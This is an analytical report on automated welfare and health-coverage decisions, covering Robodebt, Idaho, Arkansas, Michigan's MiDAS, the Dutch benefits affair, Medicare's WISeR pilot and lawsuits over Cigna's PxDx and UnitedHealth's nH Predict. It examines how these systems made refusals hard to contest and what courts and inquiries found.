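The department treated silence as agreement. About 60% of the people in its 2015 pilot did not respond, far more than it had assumed when it estimated the savings. According to The Canberra Times' *Robodebt rolled out despite pilot problems*, Jason Ryman, a director in the compliance branch, wrote in an email that people who chose not to make contact "are satisfied with the information in the letter". He later accepted that some might not have received the letter.

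Officials told the Senate committee about a different payment in the department, where 65,000 people received a debt after ignoring reminders to update their details. About 21,000 of them later had the debt reduced to zero. In Robodebt, the department had used income averaging to raise debts against 99,404 people by late January 2017, or 76% of those who had gone through the online system.

Human Services pointed out that about 80% of its early letters led to a debt. Critics called the other 20% an error rate. Neither number measures accuracy, because the 80% includes false debts that nobody had disputed. Under the version of the scheme that began in February 2017, about 48% of people who received a letter turned out to have no debt. By then the department was using registered post, and it later hired more staff to answer calls. The figures are not strictly comparable, because the later letters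 went to different people about different years, but they suggest that many of the earlier debts would have disappeared if people had had a better chance to respond.

In early 2017, Tudge's office gave journalists information about recipients who had publicly criticised the scheme. The commission called this an abuse of power and thought it largely explained a drop in Robodebt stories at the time. One witness agreed that it had "a chilling effect" on people who wanted to complain, according to commission text reposted by North Coast Voices.

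### Warnings from staff

Employees noticed the errors early. Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer, raised concerns with her supervisor and then with more senior managers in 2016. In January 2017 she wrote to Kathryn Campbell, the head of Human Services. The commission found that Campbell did not engage with what Taylor had told her.

The Centrelink worker who spoke to the journalist that month listed specific faults. For example, the system counted some people's income twice when it did not recognise two versions of an employer's name as the same business. Tudge dictated a response within 15 minutes of hearing about the allegations, but it did not address incorrect debts. The government publicly dismissed the claims while introducing a manual check for some of the same problems.

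Managers also avoided receiving bad news in writing. They drafted a brief on the pilot for Campbell but did not send it. In 2017 the department hired the consultancy PricewaterhouseCoopers, which nearly finished a report critical of the scheme. The commission concluded that Campbell had decided the firm should not deliver it.

### Hundreds of tribunal rulings, and no precedent

Recipients could appeal to the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, an independent body that reviewed government decisions. On 8 March 2017 Terry Carney, a law professor who sat on the tribunal, ruled that averaging could not prove a debt. He also found that recipients were not responsible for supplying payslips to disprove one. He reached the same conclusion in four more cases that year.

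Human Services did what the tribunal ordered for the individual but went on averaging other people's income. It did not appeal to the tribunal's second tier, where the case would have become public. First-tier hearings were private and the decisions unpublished, so people who later received letters could not know that someone had already won on the same point.

The commission counted 431 cases in which the tribunal did not accept debts calculated by averaging, according to The Canberra Times' *Like reading your own obituary*. Bill Shorten, a minister in the government that set up the inquiry, put the number at 424 in the Department of Social Services' *Questions on the Robodebt Royal Commission*. In another 114 cases the tribunal accepted averaging, but the commission found that those decisions did not consider the relevant law. Together, the 545 cases amount to about one for every 700 people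 who eventually received a refund.

The lack of appeals was unusual. Carney testified that the department normally "rapidly appealed" rulings that threatened a major policy (The New Daily, *Flawed assumptions underpinned robodebt*, 2023). Elizabeth Bundy, who was in charge of appeals, admitted that she had never read the March 2017 ruling (The New Daily, *Official never read key robodebt ruling*, 2023). The law required the government to apply its policy with due regard to relevant tribunal decisions.

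A single public ruling could have defeated the whole scheme, but the rulings were kept secret. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Learning from merits review* quotes a later judgment in which the Federal Court said the government could have prevented the hardship by heeding the rulings or appealing them to a court.

Bundy sent summaries of the tribunal cases to the department's chief lawyer in April and May 2017, so the information reached people who could have acted on it but did not. This was not quite the accountability sink that Davies describes, in which complaints never reach anyone who can act.

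### What officials told the cabinet and the Ombudsman

In 2014, lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for welfare law, warned that debts calculated by averaging might not be consistent with the legislation. In February 2015, Scott Morrison, then the social services minister, signed a proposal which mentioned that the law would have to change. But the version that went to a cabinet committee in March left out averaging and said there would be "no change to how income is assessed or overpayments calculated". The cabinet approved it without any change in the law.

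The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about the federal government, began an inquiry in January 2017. Officials from Social Services met his staff on 16 January and did not mention the 2014 advice. They then obtained new advice from one of the same lawyers. It approved averaging "as a last resort" but cited no legislation or court decision. The commission found that Serena Wilson, a deputy head of the department, decided to send the Ombudsman only the new advice.

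His staff asked again after they saw the proposal Morrison had signed. On 1 March Social Services sent them both pieces of advice and a false explanation of why they differed. The department claimed that Human Services had answered the original concerns by giving people a chance to correct the data, but that chance had always been part of the plan.

The Ombudsman's report in April 2017 criticised technical problems but concluded that the scheme's rules reflected the law. Ministers and officials cited it for years as proof that Robodebt was legal. Like the university department chair who used her committee in the agency-laundering example, they presented a neutral body's approval of a decision that was their own. When the Ombudsman drafted a section on legality for a follow-up report in 2019, Renée Leon, then head of Human Services, told him that the legal position was "not uncertain", and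 he removed the section. Government lawyers gave her contrary advice two weeks later, but she did not correct what she had told him.

### How the scheme ended

In August 2018 the law firm Clayton Utz gave Social Services draft advice that the government could not determine entitlement by averaging. The department paid the firm but never had the advice finalised. Two recipients, Madeleine Masterton and Deanna Amato, took the government to the Federal Court in 2019. Human Services recalculated Masterton's debt as zero, hoping to end her case before a judge could rule on averaging.

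In September 2019 the Solicitor-General, the government's senior legal adviser, concluded that averaged tax data could not establish a debt without other evidence. The government then settled with Amato, and as part of the settlement the court declared in November that averaged income could not show that a debt existed. By then the government had announced that it would stop raising debts on that basis alone.

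The Australian government later refunded A$746 million to about 381,000 people and cancelled A$1.751 billion in debts. According to BTW Media, it settled a class action in November 2020, on the day the trial was due to start, for A$112 million, including legal costs. In September 2025 it agreed to pay a further A$475 million, subject to the court's approval, after the class action's lawyers reopened the case using evidence from the royal commission.

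Money could not repair all the harm. The commission heard from the mothers of two young men who had died by suicide after the government pursued them under the scheme, and it was confident that there had been other such deaths.

The royal commission referred six people to the National Anti-Corruption Commission, which investigates federal officials and politicians. In *Operation Myrtleford* (March 2026), the anti-corruption commission found that two of them had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. Mark Withnell, a senior manager at Human Services, had intentionally misled Social Services officials while the departments were preparing the 2015 cabinet proposal. Wilson had intentionally misled the Ombudsman. The anti-corruption commission found no corrupt conduct by the other four: Campbell, Morrison, the Human Services lawyer Annette Musolino and the Social Services official Catherine Halbert.

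The anti-corruption commission's findings are narrower than the royal commission's. The royal commission found, for example, that Campbell knew the cabinet proposal was misleading and stayed silent, and that Morrison failed to make an obvious inquiry about it. The anti-corruption commission had to decide whether conduct met a legal definition of corruption, and a serious failure of duty may not meet it. It did not refer Withnell or Wilson to prosecutors, because key admissions they made to investigators would be inadmissible in a criminal trial.

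### What the evidence shows about motive

The government wanted to save money, and it expected the 2015 package to save A$1.7 billion over five years, mostly through Robodebt. The plan depended on removing staff from the process. Scott Britton, a national manager at Human Services, told the royal commission that "the emphasis was on the dollars". He also described an "overwhelming" workload of discrepancies that staff could not check.

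The government eventually budgeted for A$4.772 billion in savings from Robodebt, including later extensions of the scheme. It saved about A$406 million but spent about A$971 million running the scheme and winding it back, a net loss of A$565 million.

It is less clear whether anyone wanted to make debts harder to contest. The missing phone number was a deliberate barrier, but the documented reason was to save staff time by moving people online. Holmes put to Ryman the "cynical view" that the department had gone ahead because the pilot showed that most people would not respond and it could then raise debts against them. He replied, "We certainly wanted our customers to engage with us."

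The original estimates partly support him, since they assumed that far more people would reply. But the department went ahead after the pilot had shown otherwise, and it left the phone number off letters to people who might need to dispute a debt. To save money, officials at least accepted that debts would be difficult to contest. Showing that they wanted people to give up would take more direct evidence.

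The evidence of deliberate concealment is much stronger. People removed references to income averaging from a cabinet paper, withheld legal advice, and misled an investigator. They could have used the same methods to hide an unlawful scheme run entirely by clerks.

The government also made little attempt to blame the software. Tudge praised the scheme as a "great example of the Government using technology". When criticism grew, ministers insisted that the department had not changed how it assessed income. Officials complained that recipients had not engaged with them, and Campbell told senators that media coverage had increased people's distress. Robodebt is therefore weak evidence that institutions use software to divert blame, although it strongly supports the claim that an automated system can make decisions harder to contest.

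### Reform, and another unlawful system

The royal commission recommended that the government consider a general law on automated decisions. People would have a clear way to seek review, departments would explain their systems in plain language, and independent experts could examine the rules behind them. The commission also proposed having a body audit these systems and publishing first-tier tribunal decisions that raise important legal questions.

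Publishing the software's rules would have made averaging easier to identify, but by December 2016 the Australian Council of Social Service had already described the problem to the minister. Critics lacked an authoritative public ruling that averaging was unlawful, so publishing the tribunal's decisions might have ended Robodebt sooner than publishing its code.

The Australian Government published its *Government Response* in November 2023. The government accepted all 56 numbered recommendations, at least in principle, according to Services Australia, which replaced Human Services. Progress on automated decisions has been slower than that suggests. The Attorney-General's Department consulted the public on a general law between November 2024 and January 2025. A narrower change to privacy law, due to take effect on 10 December 2026, requires organisations to disclose in their privacy policies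 when they use personal information in automated decisions that significantly affect people. It does not give those people a right to have a decision reviewed.

Another automated welfare system, the Targeted Compliance Framework, ran into similar trouble. It began in 2018 and penalises unemployed people who miss appointments or fail to meet other requirements attached to their benefits. Software applies many of the penalties. In 2022 Parliament changed the law so that officials had to consider a person's circumstances before cancelling payments. In August 2025 the Commonwealth Ombudsman found that the government had kept cancelling payments without doing this, and that 964 people had lost their benefits as a result.

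## Do other public programmes show the same pattern?

People in Idaho, Arkansas, Michigan and the Netherlands faced some of the same obstacles as people in Robodebt. The three US state governments used software to cut care or accuse people of fraud. The Dutch scandal was harsher, though software played a smaller part in it. A fifth programme, which the US government began in January 2026, pays companies to screen requests for medical care with AI.

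### Idaho's secret care budgets

Idaho's Medicaid programme pays for care at home for about 3,600 adults with developmental disabilities, and each year it sets a limit on what each of them can spend. The U.S. District Court for the District of Idaho's *Memorandum Decision and Order* (2016) describes how an assessor visited each person, ticked boxes on a six-page form about needs such as feeding and toileting, and typed the answers into a computer. To set the limit, software started from a fixed sum and added or subtracted an amount for each answer. For one woman, it started at $24,476.75, subtracted $3,190.68 because of her age and added $8,881.87 because of her living situation.

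In 2011 Idaho cut some people's budgets, by as much as 42% according to a complaint that Courthouse News Service quotes. According to the ACLU of Idaho's *K.W. v. Armstrong*, the state refused to disclose the formula, calling it a trade secret. The ACLU, a civil liberties group, sued in January 2012 on behalf of people whose budgets had fallen. The state's notices included the completed form and the resulting sums, but the court found that they did not explain why a budget had gone down.

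An appeal was unlikely to help. The managers who reviewed appeals first could raise a budget only to protect the person's health and safety, and a hearing officer could send a decision back but could not raise the budget. The state had once let staff reconsider the software's figure on request, and they increased 62% of the budgets they reconsidered before the state abolished the process. Like an insurer's overturn rate, that percentage covers only the people who asked for a review.

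Early in the case, the state had to reveal its formula, which let the plaintiffs' lawyers examine how it had built the tool. The state had started with 3,512 people's records but could use only 733 of them. Many of the rest contained errors, including a budget of $24 million for one person. Officials estimated that the tool gave 10% to 15% of people too little, but they had never checked. The state replied that the average person spent less than their budget, but the judge, B. Lynn Winmill, thought this did not address the people who needed more.

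Winmill ruled in March 2016 that the state had violated participants' constitutional right to due process because it "arbitrarily deprives participants of their property rights", as quoted in the ACLU of Idaho's *Ruling Mandates Important Protections for Due Process Rights of Idahoans*. He also awarded the plaintiffs $400,234 in legal fees for four years' work, including an investigation of the tool that he considered crucial to their arguments. Someone appealing alone could hardly have paid for that investigation.

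The state agreed in a settlement to build a fairer system, and people could see the parts of their assessment they needed for an appeal. But its contractor then chose a new assessment tool owned by a professional association. The association would not let participants see the user's manual "under any circumstances", according to the U.S. District Court for the District of Idaho's *Memorandum Decision and Order* (2023). It was selling the same manual on its public website. Magistrate Judge Candy W. Dale told the state either to give the manual to people who asked for it in an appeal or to find another vendor, according to Lutz (2023), in *Federal judge makes ruling on Idaho Medicaid lawsuit*.

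In 2024 the court appointed an outside expert to speed up the process, and in late 2025 the ACLU said that Idaho still had no fair replacement. Pi and colleagues advise people who challenge AI systems to treat putting a victory into practice as a separate stage that needs its own pressure. In Idaho that stage has taken longer than winning the original lawsuit. However, an early court order had restored the plaintiffs' budgets, so they did not have to live with the cuts while they waited.

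### Arkansas and the objective formula

Until 2016, nurses in Arkansas used their own judgement to decide how many hours of home care a disabled or elderly person on Medicaid would get. The state then had them ask a long list of standard questions and enter the answers into software, which sorted people into groups, each with a fixed number of hours. Tammy Dobbs, who has cerebral palsy and needs help getting out of bed, went from 56 hours a week to 32, although her condition had not improved. When people asked the nurses for a reason, the nurses said the computer had decided.

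The state defended the change as more objective, because two nurses might give different hours to people with the same needs, or favour patients they liked, while the software would not. This was a reasonable argument for consistency, but it didn't show that the hours were adequate. The questions could also fail to capture a person's needs. In one case an assessor recorded that a person had no foot problems because the foot had been amputated.

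When Legal Aid of Arkansas sued on behalf of its clients in state court in 2017, the state argued that they should first have used the department's internal appeals. Courts often require this because an agency may correct its own mistake and make a lawsuit unnecessary. But the internal appeals were suited to disputing the answers in one person's assessment, and the plaintiffs objected to the formula, which a hearing officer could not strike down. That November, the Arkansas Supreme Court left in place an order protecting the plaintiffs.

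The lawyers also found mistakes in the software, including one in how it handled cerebral palsy. Nurses' judgements would have been harder to test, since there was no formula to examine. But the state court's final ruling in 2018 struck down the rule because the state had not properly notified the public before adopting it, not because of the mistakes. The plaintiffs defeated that formula but did not establish that a formula should not set people's hours, and Arkansas later moved to a different assessment system.

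### Michigan's 62,784 fraud findings

Michigan's unemployment agency introduced MiDAS, the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, in October 2013. It compared what claimants and employers had reported, and it could find a person guilty of fraud without any employee looking at the case. Some of the discrepancies it found were false, because the software spread a worker's quarterly pay evenly across the weeks. Robodebt later averaged a whole year's pay in much the same way.

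MiDAS sent the person a questionnaire, often through an online account that they had stopped checking when their benefits ended. If they did not answer within about ten days, the software could treat their silence as grounds for finding fraud. The state then demanded the benefits back with interest and a penalty of up to four times the amount, and it could take wages and tax refunds. Some people first learned of the accusation when the state took their money, after the 30-day appeal period had passed.

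The agency later reviewed 62,784 fraud findings from the system's first two years or so. Software alone had made 40,195 of them, and 85% of those were wrong. Staff had taken some part in the other 22,589, and 44% of those were wrong. Together that is about 44,000 false findings. (The often-quoted error rate of 93% comes from an earlier review of 22,427 automated findings.)

This is better evidence than an overturn rate, because the agency did not wait for people to appeal. It also allows a rare comparison between decisions made with and without staff. The automated findings were wrong about twice as often, although the two groups may have contained different kinds of case. Staff were working with the same system, so the 44% is not the error rate of an ordinary human investigation, but it suggests that adding an employee to a badly designed process left much of the problem in place.

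Some of the people MiDAS had accused sued in 2015, and the state argued that they were too late. A lower court agreed, counting the filing deadline from the date of the agency's notices. The Michigan Supreme Court reversed that decision in 2019, counting from when the state took the plaintiffs' property. In 2022 it ruled that they could seek damages for violations of due process. The state agreed to a $20 million settlement that October, nine years after MiDAS began. It had already refunded a similar sum to people it had wrongly penalised.

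### What the risk score did in the Netherlands

In the Dutch childcare benefits affair, tens of thousands of parents wrongly faced demands to repay benefits, in some cases tens of thousands of euros. The demands resulted from a risk score, a severe reading of the law, and the way officials treated parents, so the algorithm was only one cause of what is often described as an algorithmic scandal.

From 2013 the Dutch tax authority used a machine-learning model to score benefit applications for the risk that they were incorrect, and sent the highest-scoring ones to officials to check. Having a nationality other than Dutch could raise the score, which the Dutch privacy regulator found discriminatory. According to Amnesty International, the officials did not learn why the model had chosen an application, so they could not have told the parents. The tax authority used the score to decide who would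 have to prove their entitlement, not to refuse benefits directly.

Under the law as the authority and the courts read it, a parent who was checked and could not document part of what she had paid for childcare might have to repay the benefit for the entire year. If she had paid €9,000 of a required €10,000, she could lose the whole benefit rather than a tenth of it. The Council of State, the highest court for such disputes, upheld this approach for years and abandoned it only in October 2019. Parents could get a hearing before then, but the standard the court applied made it of little use.

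Officials also caused harm themselves. An anti-fraud team stopped payments to whole groups of parents because it suspected the agency that had arranged their childcare. The team chose these groups through its own investigations, so the risk score cannot explain why they were targeted. The authority left documents out of court files, and it denied many parents an affordable payment plan by classing them as deliberate or grossly negligent offenders. In 2017 one of its lawyers, Sandra Palmen, advised that it had acted unlawfully towards one of these groups and should compensate them, but her superiors did not follow her advice.

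The anti-fraud team and the repayment rule would have ruined families even without the risk score. If the repayment rule had been proportionate, a parent the score singled out would have faced an unfair check and perhaps a small bill. The score matters most in explaining who suffered. In December 2020 a parliamentary inquiry criticised ministers, officials, parliament and the courts, and the government resigned the following month. Later governments have struggled to process the compensation claims.

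### Medicare's WISeR pilot

Traditional Medicare, the part of the programme that the government runs directly, has seldom required doctors to get approval before treating a patient. On 1 January 2026 the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services, which administers Medicare, began a pilot called WISeR (Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction). Doctors in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington must now either get prior authorisation for 13 services, such as steroid injections in the spine, or have the claim reviewed before Medicare pays it. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, cites an estimate that the pilot could affect up to 6.4 million people.

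Six technology companies handle the requests. Hanson (2026) explains in *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings as Patients Fear Care* that they can use AI, but that a human clinician must review every refusal. Each company earns a share of the money Medicare saves when a request does not lead to a paid claim. EFF puts the share at up to 20%. The company loses its payment for a case if the patient wins an appeal, and poor scores for accuracy and speed reduce its rate by only 5% to 10%, according to a CMS guide that EFF obtained.

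These safeguards leave much of the incentive intact. Suppose a company wrongly refuses a $2,000 procedure and earns 20% of the saving, or $400. If patients appeal and win as often as they did in Medicare Advantage in 2024, the company loses that payment about 9% of the time and keeps $363 on average. A 10% cut for poor quality takes off about $36 more. The cut would also apply to the company's other cases, so careless refusals cost it more than this example implies, but it can still earn more by refusing than by approving. Medicare pays its usual contractors for the cost of their reviews, so they have no such incentive.

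EFF sued CMS for records in March 2026 and published about 1,000 pages in September, including contracts, status reports and complaints from doctors. One request had gone unanswered for 83 days, although companies are supposed to respond within three. Two companies had refused more than 20,000 requests in the first three months, and one of them, Virtix, refused more than it approved. We can't tell how many of those refusals were wrong without knowing what the doctors asked for.

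*New Records Obtained by EFF Expose More Problems with Medicare's AI Experiment* (Cohen and Guariglia, 2026) announced over 800 further pages of records in October. EFF's case page lists what the suit has obtained, including the applications of 66 companies that wanted to take part and CMS's letters to four of the six it chose, which Hanson describes. In February CMS told Genzeon, which covers New Jersey, that 459 cases were awaiting a decision letter. CMS had learned that Zyter, in Arizona, had sent no decision letters. In March it questioned Virtix about blank or incomplete letters and about its pattern of refusals.

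Patients cannot easily appeal decisions that have not been sent out. Genzeon and Zyter mostly blamed their problems on a rushed start, and Zyter said its technical faults had not affected clinical review. The records contain much more about these administrative failures than about the AI. EFF had asked for tests of the software's accuracy and bias, but wrote in September that little was known about the systems the companies were using.

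In Ohio, the failure initially favoured patients. About a month before the launch, Innovaccer, the company for the state, told CMS that its software was unfinished and that it would approve every request until the software worked. Ohio's doctors still complained of long delays, during which patients waited in pain. Michigan's system, by contrast, treated a missing answer as grounds for a penalty. When software is incomplete or lacks information, the programme's designers choose whether it pays or refuses by default.

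WISeR has reduced the use of the services it covers. Researchers at Brown University and the University of Minnesota found significant declines, according to *Medicare’s prior-authorization pilot led to an immediate drop in use of services* (Brown University School of Public Health, 2026). *Prior authorization program decreased utilization of low value care* (Levin-Scherz, 2026) reports that in the first six months, steroid injections fell by about 15% and other targeted services by about 20% compared with other states, while the use of services outside the pilot did not change significantly. The data included patients who were not on Medicare, so the fall among Medicare patients may have been larger.

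CMS chose services that it considers prone to waste or fraud, and some of the decline is probably in care that patients were better off without. But the totals don't distinguish unnecessary procedures from useful ones, or refusals from requests that doctors never made. They also can't separate the effect of AI from the effect of prior authorisation itself, which reduced drug use in Medicare when doctors were still sending forms by fax. Testing the AI would require comparing it with human reviewers who applied the same rules and had the same financial incentive.

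The pilot has already faced more outside scrutiny than Robodebt did in its first year. In May the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, concluded that WISeR "effectively transfers decision-making authority" over some claims to the companies, and that CMS should have submitted it to Congress first. In July the Senate voted 50 to 46 against taking up a proposal to repeal the pilot. A House committee had approved a ban on funding it, but Congress left the ban out of the temporary spending law that runs until 11 December.

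### Which features recur

| Programme | What the software decided | What people learned | What blocked a challenge | Who answered, and when |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Idaho | A yearly care budget | The sums, but not why they had fallen | A secret formula, and hearing officers who could not raise budgets | A federal court in 2016, four years after the suit began |
| Arkansas | Weekly hours of home care | That the computer had set their hours | Internal appeals that could not change the formula | State courts in 2017 and 2018, within about two years |
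| Michigan | Whether a person had committed fraud | Often nothing until the state took money | Unread notices and short deadlines | The agency's own review by 2017, and a settlement after nine years |
| Netherlands | Whose application officials would check | Not why they had been selected | Incomplete files, and courts that upheld full repayment | A parliamentary inquiry in 2020, after about seven years |
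| WISeR | Recommendations on requests for care, with a clinician reviewing refusals | In some states, a late or blank letter, or none | Delays, and little information about the AI | CMS within weeks, on the delays and letters; other complaints are unresolved |

The most consistent feature is a missing or inadequate explanation. The second is that ordinary appeals did not correct the source of the problem. An Idaho hearing officer could not change a budget. An Australian tribunal member could cancel one person's debt, but the department went on averaging everyone else's income. In all four of the older cases, people needed a court or a parliament to change the system, and they sought that change as a group.

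Other features vary more. Idaho claimed its formula was a trade secret, but people in Michigan could have challenged the spreading of income with a few payslips if they had heard about the accusation in time. Michigan put the burden of proof on people who might not know they were suspects, and Dutch parents had to document their whole entitlement. The disputes in Idaho and Arkansas were instead about how much care a disability required. Only WISeR pays companies for refusals. Human involvement ranged from none in many Michigan cases to a great deal in the Netherlands, where parents still could not get a fair hearing.

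Idaho and Arkansas are the most useful cases for testing the claim that automation makes refusals harder to contest, because people had previously made or corrected the same decisions there. In both states, someone with unusual needs lost access to an official who could take those needs into account. But each state also had to write its rule down, which let lawyers find errors in it and seek a remedy for everyone affected.

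These programmes are a biased sample. Lawyers and journalists pursued them because the harm was severe and provable, so the cases are likely to overstate how often automated refusals go wrong. They may also overstate how often people eventually win. A programme that refuses people small sums may never attract a lawyer, and one that works well rarely makes the news. Research can have the same bias. Pi and colleagues found some of their 43 cases by searching a database of AI incidents for words such as "lawsuit" and "protest", which would miss any system that nobody had challenged.

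WISeR has a partial advantage because critics and researchers began following it before anyone knew how it would turn out. But they chose it because it was controversial. To learn how common these problems are, someone would have to list all the programmes that use software to refuse people, pick some at random, and check a sample of refusals from each.

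## What do the lawsuits against health insurers allege, and what has been proved?

Patients have sued the American health insurers Cigna, UnitedHealth and Humana over their use of software in refusing to pay for care. No court has ruled that any of the three broke the law. Most of what the public knows comes from the patients' allegations, the companies' replies, a Senate investigation, and internal Cigna documents that journalists obtained.

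When an insurer asks a judge to dismiss a case at the start, the judge generally assumes that the patients' factual allegations are true and decides whether they would amount to a breach of the law. If the judge lets a claim proceed, the patients still have to prove those allegations.

### How PxDx refuses a claim

Cigna's system, PxDx (short for procedure-to-diagnosis), handles bills for tests and treatments that patients have already had. The nonprofit news organisation ProPublica described it in March 2023 in an investigation with The Capitol Forum, using internal documents and interviews with former employees.

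By that account, a Cigna team led by Alan Muney, a former paediatrician, listed the diagnoses that justified each test. When a bill arrives, software checks the doctor's diagnosis code against the list. If the code is there, Cigna can pay automatically. Otherwise, the software marks the bill for refusal and sends it to a medical director, a doctor Cigna employs to review claims. Former employees said that the medical directors signed these refusals in batches without seeing any patient records, and one former Cigna doctor said, "It takes all of 10 seconds to do 50 ..."

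PxDx is a simple fixed rule that Cigna adopted more than a decade before the investigation. The dispute is about whether a doctor makes the decision, and it would be much the same if the list were on paper.

According to the documents, Cigna's doctors refused over 300,000 claims this way in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. One medical director, Cheryl Dopke, refused 121,000 claims in two months. At the average speed, that would have taken her about 40 hours. ProPublica could not establish how many claims PxDx approved, so these figures don't give a refusal rate.

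One of the refusals Dopke signed was for Nick van Terheyden, himself a doctor, who had a $350 blood test for vitamin D deficiency. The test found a deficiency, but Cigna told him that the test had not been medically necessary. This refusal may have been automatic, but when he appealed, a second Cigna doctor upheld it on the circular grounds that his records did not show an earlier deficiency. He then went to an independent reviewer, who decided that the test was justified, and Cigna paid seven months after the test.

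### Small bills and few appeals

Former executives told ProPublica that the usual process for refusing a claim, in which a nurse and then a doctor reviewed it, could cost a few hundred dollars. The tests on the PxDx list typically cost about as much. Muney said that insurers did not want to review claims when a review cost more than the bill, so Cigna had paid them without review. PxDx made these claims cheap to refuse, so Cigna no longer had that reason to pay them.

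A 2014 Cigna presentation shows the calculation for one procedure, a test for nerve damage. Cigna was then paying for every such test without review. Its officials estimated that adding the test to the list would produce more than 17,800 refusals a year and save about $2.4 million, or roughly $135 per refusal. Cigna added the test, although its officials acknowledged in the presentation that the change would create "a negative customer experience" and could increase what patients paid themselves.

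Another document contained an estimate that only 5% of people would appeal a PxDx refusal. At that rate, about 15,000 of the 300,000 refusals would have led to an appeal. Ron Howrigon, a former Cigna executive who had not worked on PxDx, described how an insurer might reason about the economics: "Why not just deny them all and see which ones come back on appeal?" Muney, who had built the system, said that it was meant to stop payment for care that Cigna considered unnecessary or harmful, and that patients could still appeal.

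The patients suing Cigna allege that it uses PxDx because it knows it will not be held accountable for wrongful refusals. The 5% estimate shows that Cigna expected few people to object, but not that it chose the system for that reason. A company confident that its refusals were correct might also want such an estimate to plan staffing for appeals.

A former Cigna executive who helped to conceive the system said that his colleagues thought it might fall into "a legal gray zone", but that the company's lawyers approved it. Muney said that his group had earlier built a similar system at UnitedHealthcare, UnitedHealth's insurance business. UnitedHealthcare did not directly answer when ProPublica asked whether it used one.

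### Cigna's reply

Cigna told ProPublica that its reporting was "biased and incomplete". It said that PxDx was created to speed up payment for routine screenings, and that the system never prevents a patient from getting care because the review happens afterwards. Howrigon disputed the claim about speeding up payment, saying that Cigna had been paying these claims before PxDx and then stopped. The nerve-test presentation supports his account for that procedure, though PxDx may have sped up payment for others.

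Cigna gives its fullest defence in the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), in which both sides summarised their cases for the court. It says that its medical directors look at the procedure, the diagnosis code, the coverage policy and other basic information before they approve a refusal, and that they can work quickly because its policies are already based on medical research. It calls the figure of 1.2 seconds inaccurate but does not give another. It also says that its letters explain the specific reason for a refusal and how to appeal, and that its medical directors will reverse a refusal if they receive evidence that the test was necessary.

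Part of this defence is reasonable. If a policy says that a test is useful only for certain conditions, and the bill lists none of them, a doctor may quickly see that the claim fails the policy. But the bill may omit a fact that makes the patient an exception. Two former Cigna doctors complained that the claims they received lacked even basic information such as the patient's gender. A medical director who has only the codes can confirm that the software applied the list correctly, but can't easily tell whether the patient needed the test.

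In its answer to the complaint, Cigna (2025) also denied that PxDx is an "algorithm". It admitted using PxDx for high-volume, low-cost tests and treatments, and to determine whether some services are medically necessary.

### What the California court has ruled

The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California dismissed much of the case against Cigna in its *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants’ Motion to Dismiss* (2025), but allowed the central question to proceed. Most of the patients' claims rest on ERISA, the federal law that governs employer benefit plans.

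The judge, Dale Drozd, found that three of the six patients had not shown that PxDx was involved in their refusals. One of the three was Suzanne Kisting-Leung, and the case is still named after her. A Cigna medical officer stated that every PxDx refusal produces a separate letter, and that the company had sent none to these three. The patients replied that Cigna routinely hides its use of PxDx, but they had no evidence for this. Someone refused by a hidden system would probably have been unable to get such evidence at that stage, although the patients may equally have been wrong about what had happened to them.

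Drozd also dismissed the patients' claim that Cigna owed them payment for their tests, because they had not identified terms in their plans that entitled them to it. He allowed them to try again, but they went ahead with only the remaining claims.

Randall Rentsch, a patient, lost some of his claims because he filed them too late. The complaint stated that Cigna had sent him a letter in 2016 mentioning PxDx, though he said he learned what Cigna was doing only from the 2023 article. Drozd held that the letter had given him enough notice to start the time limit on his state-law claim. Cigna has since denied sending him that letter. Rentsch's claim that Cigna breached its duties in running his plan survived, because the deadline for that claim depends on what a person actually knew.

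The patients' plans promised that a medical director would decide whether care was medically necessary. Cigna argued that PxDx satisfied this because doctors signed the refusals. Drozd rejected the argument, writing that the promise could not mean letting an algorithm decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button". If the patients can prove that PxDx worked this way, they have a strong case that Cigna broke the terms of their plans.

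The judge also let two patients proceed under a California law that allows only a licensed health professional to refuse care as medically unnecessary. In his view, a doctor who spent 1.2 seconds on a claim could not even oversee the software. At that stage he had to assume the figure was correct, and Cigna can still dispute it.

Other patients have brought a similar suit in Connecticut. Law360's *Snyder et al v. Cigna Group et al* (2023) reports that Cigna asked the court to dismiss it, arguing that it relied on a "misleading" news article. Lawyers in the two cases are sharing evidence. By August 2026, Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages in the California case. Van Terheyden had never heard of PxDx when he received his $350 bill, and it took a class action to get these documents.

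### What nH Predict forecasts

The suit against UnitedHealth concerns much larger bills and a different kind of software. UnitedHealth's subsidiary naviHealth manages the care that people on Medicare Advantage plans receive after leaving hospital, often in a skilled nursing facility, and uses a statistical tool called nH Predict. Patients and their families allege that UnitedHealth used this tool in place of doctors to stop paying for care the patients still needed.

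Gene Lokken, whose estate leads the case, went into hospital in Wisconsin in May 2022 with a fractured leg and ankle. In its *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026), UnitedHealth Group admits that he was having physical therapy in early July, that people appealed on his behalf after it refused coverage, and that it did not cover the services he received afterwards. The company denies wrongdoing and disputes nearly all of the complaint's other allegations.

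UnitedHealth Group describes the tool in its *Defendants’ Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs’ Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026). nH Predict uses data on past patients to estimate how long someone will stay in the nursing facility, how much function they will regain, what help they will need at home, and how likely they are to go back to hospital. About 2,000 nurses, therapists and other licensed professionals work with patients and facilities as care coordinators. They can approve more care but can't refuse it. If a coordinator can't establish that a patient still qualifies, the case goes to one of about 122 doctors who serve as medical directors. UnitedHealth says these doctors apply Medicare's criteria to each patient and do not rely on nH Predict when they refuse coverage.

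But a forecast can affect refusals even if no doctor looks at it. UnitedHealth says that coordinators use nH Predict to help decide when to review a patient's care. Suppose the tool predicts that a woman will need 16 days in a nursing facility, so her coordinator schedules a review for day 14. If it had predicted 30 days, her file might not have come up for another two weeks. Even if doctors apply the criteria honestly, some patients will fail reviews that they would not otherwise have had so soon. UnitedHealth replies that Medicare requires regular assessments anyway, and that coordinators choose the dates using their own clinical judgement.

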